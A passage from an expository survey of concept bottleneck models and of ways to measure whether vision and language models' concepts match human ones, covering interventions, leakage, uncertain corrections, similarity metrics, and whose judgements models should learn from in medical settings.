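Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two findings per X-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A later section covers human studies that test whether people achieve similar gains. The independent model benefited most when all ten findings were corrected, because its second part had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ at 0.01, corrections made the X-ray grades slightly less accurate. Its concept values no longer matched what their names meant, so the second part could not use true values well.

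In most of these models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. But a clinician who points out an irregular border also gives some evidence about the colours, because the two tend to occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses this evidence by learning typical combinations of concepts. The model gives each image a probability of belonging to each combination, and a correction updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

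Suppose that there are two combinations, "untidy" and "tidy", and that a lesion has a 30% chance of being untidy. Irregular borders occur in 90% of untidy lesions and 10% of tidy ones, and several colours in 80% and 20%. At first the probability of several colours is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

When the clinician confirms the irregular border, the chance that the lesion is untidy becomes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, and the probability of several colours rises to 0.68, so correcting one concept also partly corrects the other. On CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged over the first 100 corrections was 45% when Park's model had a single combination, which leaves the concepts unconnected, and 51% when it had 200. The same mechanism could cause errors in unusual cases where features that normally go together do not.

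### Who chooses the concepts

Experts are the obvious source of concepts when a profession already has a standard vocabulary, as radiologists do for arthritic knees. But their time is expensive, and their lists may include signs too rare for a model to learn. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, trained a model to recognise malignant skin conditions from findings that two dermatologists had selected, such as "plaque" and "scale". The dataset had 48 findings, but the researchers kept only the 22 that occurred at least 50 times. Leaving out rare findings makes sense statistically, but a rare finding may decide a case. The model predicted 91% of the findings and 88% of the diagnoses correctly.

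Lay annotators cost less than experts but make more mistakes. The labels for the bird photographs were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This removes many errors but also erases real differences between individual birds. Applied to patients with the same disease, it would erase differences that may be what a doctor most needs to know.

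A language model can propose concepts with almost no human effort. In the "label-free" method that Park describes, it writes a list of concepts, and CLIP, which matches images with text, scores how well each concept fits each image, so nobody has to annotate anything. But the concept labels are only as good as CLIP's scores, which may not reflect what an individual image shows. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that specialised fields may have no model able to supply such scores.

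Researchers can also look for concepts that a network has already formed. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal numbers into many separate features, which people then try to name. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that most such features in models of images and text were hard to interpret, had little effect on the output, or both, and that the concepts users wanted were often missing. The researchers removed the weakest features and added a small bottleneck for concepts that the user specifies.

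### Leakage

A concept value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called leakage. Suppose joint training leads the lesion model to output 0.9 for the irregular borders of malignant lesions and 0.7 for equally irregular borders of harmless ones. A clinician would read both values as "irregular border", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the lesions apart. Leakage makes the explanation misleading. It can also make corrections harmful, because changing the 0.7 to 1 removes the signal that the lesion was harmless.

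*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two predicted concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the true values of these concepts were useless for the task. But small variations in the predicted values helped the model tell odd from even.

Leakage is easiest to detect when the concepts are unrelated to the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this case on datasets with yes-or-no answers. A model with "soft" concepts, which can take any value between 0 and 1, was still highly accurate. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1, making it "hard", reduced accuracy to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

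Park ran a similar test on CIFAR-100 by shuffling the concept labels among the images before training. Random guessing would give 1% accuracy. The table also shows accuracy with the unshuffled labels, before and after correcting 50 concepts.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Proper labels | Proper labels, 50 corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary hard concepts | 1% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Park's model, also hard | 1% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
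| Label-free | 65% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

Corrections made the label-free model worse, and it did as well with shuffled concepts as with proper ones, so its accuracy did not depend on what the concepts meant. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps explain this by showing that if a network's representation already separates the categories, enough randomly chosen "concepts" will very probably preserve that separation, whatever they are named. The number of concepts needed grows only in proportion to the length of the representation. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts in a long list are meaningful.

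If researchers know the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts, they can treat any accuracy above it as leakage, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does. Others estimate how much more information about the answer a predicted concept contains than the true concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports such scores for four designs. An energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and answers fit together, scored close to zero because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score therefore does not show that a model uses its concepts.

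Hard concepts remove the most obvious channel for leakage but often reduce accuracy. They don't rule out leakage, since a long series of zeros and ones could also encode extra information. They also don't ensure that the model recognises a concept from the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predicted concepts back to the pixels that influenced them and found that these did not correspond to anything meaningful. For example, a skin lesion model might predict "irregular border" from the ruler that a doctor had placed beside a suspicious mole.

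### When the list of concepts is incomplete

If the lesion model has no concept for size, it must give the same answer for two lesions that differ only in size. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists of concepts are normal, because few projects can identify and annotate every relevant one. Some leakage is then necessary for accuracy, and the aim should be to control it.

Adding unnamed numbers to the bottleneck can make a model more accurate when it has only some of the named attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify birds using only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model limited to those attributes was right 47.6% of the time, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time.

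Earlier hybrids often ignored corrections because their second part could get what it needed from the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga addressed this by adding a loss that measures the error in the answer after all the named concepts have been set to their true values. This trains the second part to rely on those values and use the unnamed numbers for the rest, and corrections then improved the hybrid's accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when the unnamed part supplies what the named concepts lack and a correction changes only the concept it is meant to change. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly holds that extra information about the answer can be useful if well controlled, but holds that information about one concept should never leak into another.

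To test whether the hybrid is still interpretable, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. The hybrid seems to use the named concepts much as the strict model does. But the comparison does not show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests that they contribute a lot.

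Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the right answer either, and is less accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid when accuracy matters most. But the reply doesn't address an advantage of strict models with hard concepts, which is that their answers follow entirely from values the user can see. A clinician can therefore recompute the answer and notice that something important is missing. With the hybrid, a clinician who accepts every named concept but disagrees with the answer has nothing left to check.

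Another remedy, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, which leaves more room for information that the concept names don't capture. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this change also tends to increase leakage and may make the model harder to interpret than the original design.

### Corrections from people who are unsure

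Most experiments correct a wrong concept value by replacing it with the recorded true value, which assumes that the person making the correction is always certain and right. But a clinician looking at a blurred photograph may be only 60% sure that the border is irregular. If the clinician enters 0.6, the lesion model gives a 0.63 probability of malignancy. Software that accepts only yes or no would record a yes as 1, which discards the clinician's uncertainty and raises the probability to 0.79.

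Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when people can express doubt, starting with simulated doubt about chest X-rays and handwritten digits. Models trained only on definite labels benefited much less from uncertain corrections, even when the doubt was small. Training on uncertain concept labels, a version of the soft labels described earlier, restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

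Real doubt was harder to handle. The original annotators of the bird photographs had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the effect of a correction depended heavily on the number the researchers substituted for "probably". The effect also depended on which options the doubt covered. An annotator may hesitate between calling a beak dagger-shaped or pointed but be sure that it is not rounded. Spreading that doubt over every beak shape made the corrections much less useful.

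Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people drag bars to show how probable each option is. They asked 89 people to describe two birds each, using 28 groups of attributes, and collected 4,984 answers. People tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and a few were badly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities were far from how often they were right. Some of the participants' corrections turned a model's wrong identification into a right one, while others turned a right one into a wrong one. Models trained on uncertain labels handled the corrections better, but still not well. The results probably exaggerate the difficulty of an average case, because the researchers deliberately included many photographs that the models usually got wrong.

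### Concepts as logical predicates

A model can also connect concepts by rules, rather than by weighting them as the lesion model does. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* does this by combining neural networks with symbolic logic. It treats each concept as a logical predicate, a statement such as "x is striped" that can be true or false of an image x. It uses Logic Tensor Networks, a framework in which a predicate can also be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In one common version, "and" multiplies the values, so if "x is striped" has the value 0.9 and "x is horse-like" has 0.8, the two together have 0.72. Because the values vary smoothly, a network can learn from rules as it does from labels.

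The method starts from an ordinary trained network and a probe for each concept. In the paper's example, the network is an image classifier, and the user asks whether it treats everything horse-like and striped as a zebra. Over 3,000 images, this rule has a truth value of 0.98. The user then shows it a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, and the network classifies it as a zebra. To change this, the user adds a rule:

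horse-like and striped and not black-and-white → not a zebra

Five rounds of retraining raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94. The value of "zebra" for the quagga was then 0.08, though the network still recognised the quagga as horse-like and striped, with a value of 0.97. A rule changes how the network handles every later case of the same kind, whereas an intervention in a bottleneck model corrects only one case.

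Rules do not guarantee that the network's concepts mean what people think they mean. A network could satisfy the new rule by classifying the quagga as black-and-white, since the rule then wouldn't apply. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The paper proposes catching such shortcuts by querying the network repeatedly, but those queries depend on probes that may be wrong. Someone also has to write the rules, which is much harder for most diagnoses than for zebras.

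### Accuracy now, and a clinical test

Strict bottleneck models for images have improved. On the bird photographs, Park's model identified 72% of species, compared with 67% for an ordinary hard bottleneck built on the same network. But this comparison is with another bottleneck model, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models are still less accurate than unrestricted networks in tests by the label-free models' own developers. The loss in accuracy seems to depend mainly on how much of the task the concepts cover. There was no loss for the knee X-rays, but a large one for birds when most of the attributes were missing.

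Language models cover too many subjects for anyone to write a complete list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained with more than 33,000 named concepts. Software extracted these concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model also has unnamed concepts and a remainder for whatever neither kind captures. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from all three, so a user can see how much each named concept contributed.

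To limit leakage, the developers often replaced predicted concepts with labelled ones during training, and they penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the concepts may account for only part of the gap. In experiments with smaller models, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

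*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing these concepts corrects a model's mistakes. The researchers gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those in danger. In the cases a physician wrote, it caught 47 dangers and missed 85. The researchers then selected the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger and set them to various levels. The best setting, which switched the concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts instead corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

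Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concepts' small role in the model, citing the 99.92% of concept values that were below 0.01. That figure is weak evidence, because it still leaves about 27 active concepts out of 33,732, which could be plenty for one short description. The comparison with random concepts is much stronger evidence that these edits did not work as intended. But a program chose the edits from statistical associations, and no clinician identified a concept the model had got wrong. The edits also replaced values in the bottleneck itself, while Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its earlier layers as well. The test therefore counts against this way of editing Steerling-8B, but does not show whether a doctor's correction of a specific mistake would help.

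## Measuring whether a model's concepts match human ones

A concept bottleneck model computes values for named concepts, which an expert can check. Most models have no such values, so researchers test them indirectly by comparing which items a model represents as similar with which items people judge to be similar. Several scores summarise this comparison, and they can give conflicting results for the same model.

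### Three measures

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which a model and people pick the same item. To get the model's pick, researchers find the two items with the most similar representations and take the third. The score depends only on whether the picks match, so a near tie counts as much as an obvious difference.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, uses every pair of items. Researchers make a table of the distances between all pairs in one system, make the same table for the other system, and correlate the two. They usually correlate the ranks of the distances, which ignores how large the distances are. With no ties, the rank correlation is

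ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m · (m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two tables. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Suppose people order six pairs from most to least alike: dog–lizard, fern–banana, lizard–fern, lizard–banana, dog–fern, dog–banana. A model gives the same order but swaps the first and third pairs. Each of those pairs moves two places, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 8 and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. This suggests good agreement, but the model and people choose the same closest pair in only two of the four possible triplets.

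| Triplet | People's odd one out | Model's odd one out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog, lizard, fern | fern | dog |
| dog, lizard, banana | banana | banana |
| dog, fern, banana | dog | dog |
| lizard, fern, banana | lizard | banana |

The model gets only two triplets right, and both mistakes come from pairing the lizard with the fern. A model can also get every triplet right with a rank correlation of only 0.43, if it keeps the first two pairs in place and reverses the order of the other four. The order of those four doesn't matter because the closest pair in each triplet is either dog–lizard or fern–banana.

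Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares positions in the two spaces. Researchers first shift each space so that its average position is zero. They then compute the similarity of every pair of items, and of each item with itself, as a sum of products. This gives a table K for one system and L for the other, and

CKA = Σ K·L / √(ΣK² · ΣL²)

where the sums run over all entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either space or enlarging it evenly makes no difference. People's positions have to come from a space fitted to their judgements, such as the one derived from THINGS.

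CKA gives most weight to the dimensions along which items vary most. In another invented case, people distinguish animals from plants and, less strongly, large things from small ones. The model also distinguishes animals from plants, but its second distinction is between green things and the rest.

| Item | People (animal, large) | Model (animal, green) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 2, 1 | 2, −1 |
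| Lizard | 2, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Fern | −2, 1 | −2, 1 |
| Banana | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |

The model gets all four triplets right and has a CKA of 0.94, because the shared dimension is twice as strong as the other. Its RSA is 0.50, because it ranks the animal–plant pairs by colour, while people rank them by size. In practice, how much the two measures diverge varies. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between RSA and CKA scores across brain regions, while *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.64 across a collection of models.

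Both measures are also sensitive to repetition. If the model in the table stored its "green" value four times, this would add no information, but its CKA would fall to 0.69 and its RSA score to zero. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA can also be spuriously high when there are few items and many dimensions. Random points in a space with very many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated tables can look alike. This is a risk if, for example, radiologists have time to judge only forty X-rays and each is encoded by a thousand numbers.

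None of the three measures shows how a model uses its representation, so a classifier with a good score could still be identifying wolves by the snow in the image. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, for example, depends only on the distances between items.

### The choice of items, and fitting before the test

The choice of items can matter more than the choice of measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) studied this with vowels, whose correct arrangement is known from the acoustics of speech. It used RSA to compare 27 representations with that arrangement in 15 languages. Trained speech and audio models scored about 0.05 higher than simple measurements of the sound's frequencies. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, shifted this lead by 0.15 on average. Changing the number of vowels made almost no difference. These choices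 changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models.

The study also shows why a score needs something to compare it with. Untrained networks typically scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. Without those figures, a score of 0.50 might look like moderate success. Repeated measurements can also agree perfectly and all be wrong, for example if the software that locates the vowels makes the same mistake every time.

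Researchers also choose whether to adjust a model's representation before scoring it. They often learn a linear transformation from some human judgements, much as AligNet does with its teacher, and then test the result on others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports scores with and without this step. Fitting can reveal that a model contains the information people use but gives it the wrong weight. It can also make different models hard to tell apart.

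In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how reliably fitting models to a set of answers identifies the model that produced them. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human answers from THINGS, then used each fitted model in turn to simulate new answers, with about as much disagreement as people show. They then fitted all 20 original models to each set of simulated answers. The model that had produced the answers should have predicted them best, but even with millions of simulated answers, it did so less than 80% of the time. The errors also consistently favoured some models over others. A narrow lead after fitting is therefore weak evidence that the leading model organises things most like people.

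### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers rarely know how similar two representations are, which makes it hard to say which similarity measure is right. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training models whose relationships they could largely control. In one test, they trained some models on correct labels and others on partly or wholly randomised labels. A good measure should give two models from the same group a higher similarity score than two from different groups. In another test, they planted clues to the answer in the training data, which were reliable for some models and useless for others. Two more tests checked whether models that behaved differently also received lower similarity scores. Of the remaining two, one varied how much the training data was altered and the other compared layers within a network.

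The benchmark applied 24 measures to models of images, language and graphs (networks of linked items). No measure did best throughout. The table gives the overall ranks of three of them. Jaccard similarity, the least known of the three, measures how much each item's nearest neighbours in one model overlap with its nearest neighbours in the other.

| Measure | Language | Images | Graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
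| CKA | 1st | 8th | 11th |
| RSA | 5th | 13th | 2nd |
| Jaccard similarity | 12th | 1st | 7th |

The best measure depended on the test, even within one kind of model. For one image classifier, CKA perfectly separated groups trained on different amounts of random labelling, scoring 1.00 against 0.75 for RSA. RSA was better at separating groups trained with different amounts of image alteration, scoring 0.98 against 0.90 for CKA.

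ReSi compares models with other models, so it cannot show which measure best detects human-like concepts. But it shows that a popular measure can miss a difference researchers deliberately created. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the task, which they say researchers often fail to do.

### Scoring above human agreement

Several AligNet models matched people's majority choice on broad triplets more often than individual people did. This advantage can be large. Suppose 70% of people would choose one item and 30% another on every triplet, and five people answer each. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of the five 84% of the time. An individual matches the majority of the other four only 61% of the time, with ties broken at random.

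The model can score higher just by giving the popular answer consistently, without any insight that people lack. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that these triplets have no correct answer, so a higher score can't mean that the model is right more often. The score shows that the model predicts the group's usual choice well on this kind of question. It may still be worse than any of the five at explaining the choice or applying the same concept elsewhere.

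When a task does have correct answers, researchers can check whether a model makes mistakes on the same items as people. Accuracy alone produces some overlap. Two viewers who each recognise 80% of a set of pictures will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Error consistency measures the agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

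If the two viewers actually agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) applied this measure to 80 silhouettes of objects that ten people had tried to recognise in an earlier study. Of 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also shared people's mistakes as much as people shared each other's. SigLIP was more accurate than people but its errors were not much like theirs, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly as consistent with them as they were with each other. Eighty pictures are too few to rank the leading models reliably, but the gap between 34 and four is large.

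Results on one task were also a poor predictor of results on another. Athreya and Malladi tested the same models on grouping colours, counting sets of coloured dots and finding the odd object out. Correlations between the model rankings on the four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Anyone claiming that a model "sees like a person" therefore needs to specify the task.

### Checking single concepts

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, compare the features that sparse autoencoders find in each model, because a score for a whole space does not show which concepts match. They distinguish two kinds of match. Translation means that one model's features can reconstruct the other's representation. Concept consistency means that the corresponding features respond to the same things. For example, a model's features taken together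 might predict a doctor's findings even though no single feature stands for "fluid around the lungs".

In theory, each kind of match implies the other under certain conditions, but training for one did not produce the other. The table shows scores for pairs of vision models, where higher is better.

| Autoencoders trained for | Translation | Concept consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.00 |
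| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The researchers then checked their scores against human perception. Eight colleagues and relatives completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the images that most strongly activated a feature of one model, then chose which of two other sets of images looked more similar. One set came from the supposedly matching feature of a second model and the other from a random feature. People would have chosen the matching set 50% of the time by guessing. They chose it 52% of the time when nobody had trained the features to match, 59% when training had failed according to the benchmark, and 67% when it had succeeded.

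The order supports the benchmark, and the difference between the last two figures was statistically reliable. But people preferred the random feature in a third of the trials that the benchmark counted as successes. A good score on an automatic test of concept matching therefore does not guarantee that people will see the match.

### Capable models and understandable features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested whether more capable vision models have features that people find easier to understand, using six models and 377 participants. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers checked whether the descriptions fitted the images and agreed with each other.

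An ordinary image classifier, ViT-B, scored highest on the clicking task, at 86, where guessing scores 50. Four general-purpose models of the same size (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of these models' features also fit less well and were less consistent. Confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy, since people were most confident about DINOv2, whose features were the hardest to locate.

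The researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, but the evidence is weak because six models give very little statistical power. The clicking score had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.77 with performance on another visual task, and even the latter was not statistically significant. A real trade-off could easily produce such correlations. The study does show that, among these models, the more capable ones did not have more understandable features.

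Its positive finding, that models with human-like broad categories are easier to interpret, has the same weakness. The correlation with the clicking score was 0.84 on THINGS, which was significant, and 0.71 on the broad triplets in Levels, which was not. The strongest predictor was how concentrated a feature's response was. A feature that responds to a small region, such as a wheel, gives people something definite to point at.

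The study also found a fault in an earlier test, in which people chose which of two new images would activate a feature. When the researchers replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. They could often rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. The first model had seemed easier to interpret because people scored 83% on it and 80% on the second, but subtracting the scores from the uninformative examples reversed the models' order.

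### What colour is a word?

In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested concepts with a board game in which players connect words with colours. They asked 325 people to choose one of 480 colours for each of 15 words, from a set of 100 that included "banana", "rage" and "feminism", and excluded nine people who reported colour blindness. They then tested 162 CLIP-type models by finding the colour patch that each model rated most similar to each word.

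A choice failed if it fell outside the region expected to contain 95% of people's choices. The researchers scored each person the same way against everyone else. The table shows average failure rates for people and three families of models. The first family, based on OpenAI's original design, includes 94 of the 162 models.

| Words | People | OpenAI design | SigLIP | MobileCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
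| Food | 11% | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| Animals | 16% | 21% | 13% | 9% |
| Plants | 13% | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| Minerals | 15% | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Environment | 16% | 31% | 18% | 19% |
| Subjective ideas | 19% | 26% | 18% | 13% |
| Popular culture | 20% | 29% | 19% | 21% |

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues conclude that models match people on concrete things and diverge on abstract and social ones. For example, models agreed with people that bananas are yellow and pigs are pink, but people chose red for "rage" where the models most often chose a greyish blue, and purple for "feminism" where the models most often chose pink. The averages support a weaker conclusion. Models of the OpenAI design did well on plants and minerals and badly on subjective ideas and popular culture, but they also failed on food twice as often as people did. SigLIP and MobileCLIP did at least as well as people on subjective ideas.

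Models may fail on some cultural words because the test reflects its participants' culture. Most participants were young Spanish speakers, who associated "tractor" with yellow because of a popular song. A model trained mainly on text from other cultures is less likely to have learned that association.

The most useful part of the design may be its control, in which the researchers gave the models 16 inputs with no obvious colour, including numbers, invented words and random strings. For 27% of the models, most kinds of nonsense produced the same strong colour. Another 28% usually chose one greyish-blue patch, which was also the models' most common choice for "apple", "toad" and "winter". People also chose blue for "winter", but a different shade. A test that compared only colour names would have counted this as a match, even though a model might give the same answer to a random string.

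### A procedure for testing a model

A hospital could use four steps to test whether an image model groups chest X-rays the way its own radiologists do.

1. **Collect judgements on new scans.** The hospital should choose scans that represent the cases the model will meet, and settle the choice before seeing any scores. Neither training nor fitting should use these scans, even in other triplets. Reusing old triplets is wasteful: if the hospital sets aside half of its scans at random, only about one triplet in eight will consist entirely of scans from that half. It is better to set the scans aside first and then ask radiologists about them.
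2. **Use several measures and controls.** Odd-one-out accuracy and RSA make a good pair, because one tests the closest matches and the other the whole order. The hospital should score the model before any fitting, and score an untrained copy and individual radiologists in the same way. If the measures disagree, it should look for the pairs responsible. In the example with the dog and the banana, that search would lead straight to the lizard and the fern.
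3. **Report results by category.** A model that agrees with radiologists on 95% of triplets about common findings and guesses on rare ones still scores 89% overall if one triplet in ten concerns a rare finding. Each category needs enough triplets for its own score to be reliable.
4. **Test behaviour outside the training task.** The hospital could ask the model to recognise a new finding from a few examples, or to classify scans from a different machine. It should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the lettering at the edge of a scan. If the model has named concepts, the tests for leakage belong here too. A model whose diagnosis changes with the lettering is relying on something a radiologist would ignore, however well its similarities match.

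## When people disagree or are mistaken

The hospital in this procedure uses its own radiologists as the standard, so a model that passes will share their systematic errors as well as their skill. In other projects, people group things differently, and developers must first choose whose judgements to use. They cannot tell from the judgements alone whose concepts a model should learn or when it should depart from those concepts.

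### Whose concepts to learn

Some concepts have no equivalent in another culture. One example, from Been Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), is the Korean *jeong*, an attachment stronger than liking but weaker than love. It is never romantic, and it grows slowly. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, add that jeong can mix love with hate. Kim doubts that a translation can convey all this to someone who knows little about Korean culture.

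Suppose researchers ask people to pick the odd one out from an old classmate, a neighbour they have quarrelled with for thirty years and a new sweetheart. Someone who thinks in terms of jeong, a Korean concept of attachment that grows over time, might pick the sweetheart because that relationship is new. Someone else might pick the neighbour because they don't enjoy seeing him. If 60% of participants pick the neighbour, a model trained on majority answers learns nothing about jeong. A soft label of 60/40 keeps both answers but represents the split as uncertainty, even if every participant was certain.

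Neither group is mistaken here, so a model doesn't need to correct either. Researchers can record each participant's background and fit a separate space, or separate weights on a shared space, for each group. This requires enough judgements from each group, and a person's background is only a rough guide to how they think. When the difference matters, it may be simpler for the system to ask the user.

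Experts and lay people can also use one word for different concepts. To many patients, "flu" means any bad cold, while to a doctor it means infection with the influenza virus. A diagnostic system should reason with the doctor's concept, because the treatment depends on the virus, but it needs the patient's concept to understand "I had flu last month". Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer point out in *Alignment Games* (2026) that expertise also affects what people notice. A radiologist and a lay rater can therefore disagree about a scan without either being careless.

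Following experts is harder when they disagree. Kim remarks that even good doctors disagree, whereas chess has ratings that show who plays best. A hospital can check its doctors' judgements against what later happened to the patients, which is better evidence than seniority or a majority vote.

Wide agreement is not always a reason to follow people either. Many people judge a stranger's honesty or competence from their face, and they often agree with each other, although a face is poor evidence of character. A dataset of these judgements could have a high noise ceiling. A model that learned them could score well on every measure in the previous section, but a recruiter who relied on it would be rejecting applicants for their looks.

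In the 2026 research project *ALIGN*, Marín-Llobet plans to compare how people and vision models represent social categories and traits. The project counts a model's ability to recover demographic categories as competence, but treats over-generalisation about people's traits as evidence of a bias the model shares with humans. Models will not be trained to reproduce that bias. The project will compare models that learned from images alone, such as DINOv2, with models that learned from labels or captions. If only the caption-trained models shared people's trait judgements, the captions would be the likely source.

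Developers can leave trait ratings out of the alignment data, but a model may already have learned the prejudice from earlier training. They also need to test for it and count agreement with people's trait ratings as a fault. Removing every trace of the prejudice may not be the right aim, since a system that warns recruiters about first impressions has to represent those impressions, but it should not base its own advice on them.

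*Concept-metacognition* (Shea, 2019) describes concepts as tools that can be more or less dependable for tasks such as sorting things, learning about them and planning. By this standard, "honest-looking" is a poor tool for predicting how someone will behave, however many people use it. Developers could test other concepts the same way and depart from those that lead to bad predictions. The test is less useful for jeong or fairness, which people do not use mainly to make predictions.

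Plain errors are the simplest case in principle, because something outside people's opinions can settle who is right. A child who thinks the taller of two glasses must hold more juice is wrong, and measuring the juice will show it. Collecting more opinions helps only if people make different mistakes. If five annotators each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and err independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. If all five get the same questions wrong, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding annotators who make the same mistakes will not help.

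For medical images, the outside evidence might be a biopsy or a later scan. Developers can train the model to make diagnoses using the corrected answers, and keep the original judgements separately so that the system can use them to explain the usual mistake. Similarity judgements that contradict the correct diagnosis create another problem for decision support, which the next section covers.

### When the model knows more

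A model that is often right where people are wrong has to correct them more often. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases in a simulation, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to Park Jeong-min's *"Better Than Doctors"* (2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Physicians without references got 22% right. In MAI-DxO, several AI "physicians" propose and debate diagnoses, and the system weighs the value of each further test against its cost. On a separate set of emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

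The comparison probably overstates the system's lead over the doctors who would normally handle such cases. Park notes the news site TechCrunch's criticism that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. The simulation also did not show whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged with a Boston hospital to study real patients.

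Even so, the result is a strong reason not to train a system to copy physicians' conclusions, because a perfect copy of the generalists would have been right less than half as often as MAI-DxO on these cases.

Copying doctors' concepts could also reduce accuracy, though less obviously. Suppose two diseases need different drugs, but doctors regard them as one disease. Of the patients with this diagnosis, 60% have the first disease and 40% the second. A system that cannot represent the difference must recommend the same drug to all of them, so it is right for at most 60%. A concept bottleneck model with an incomplete list of concepts has the same weakness, but in this example no expert could supply the missing concept.

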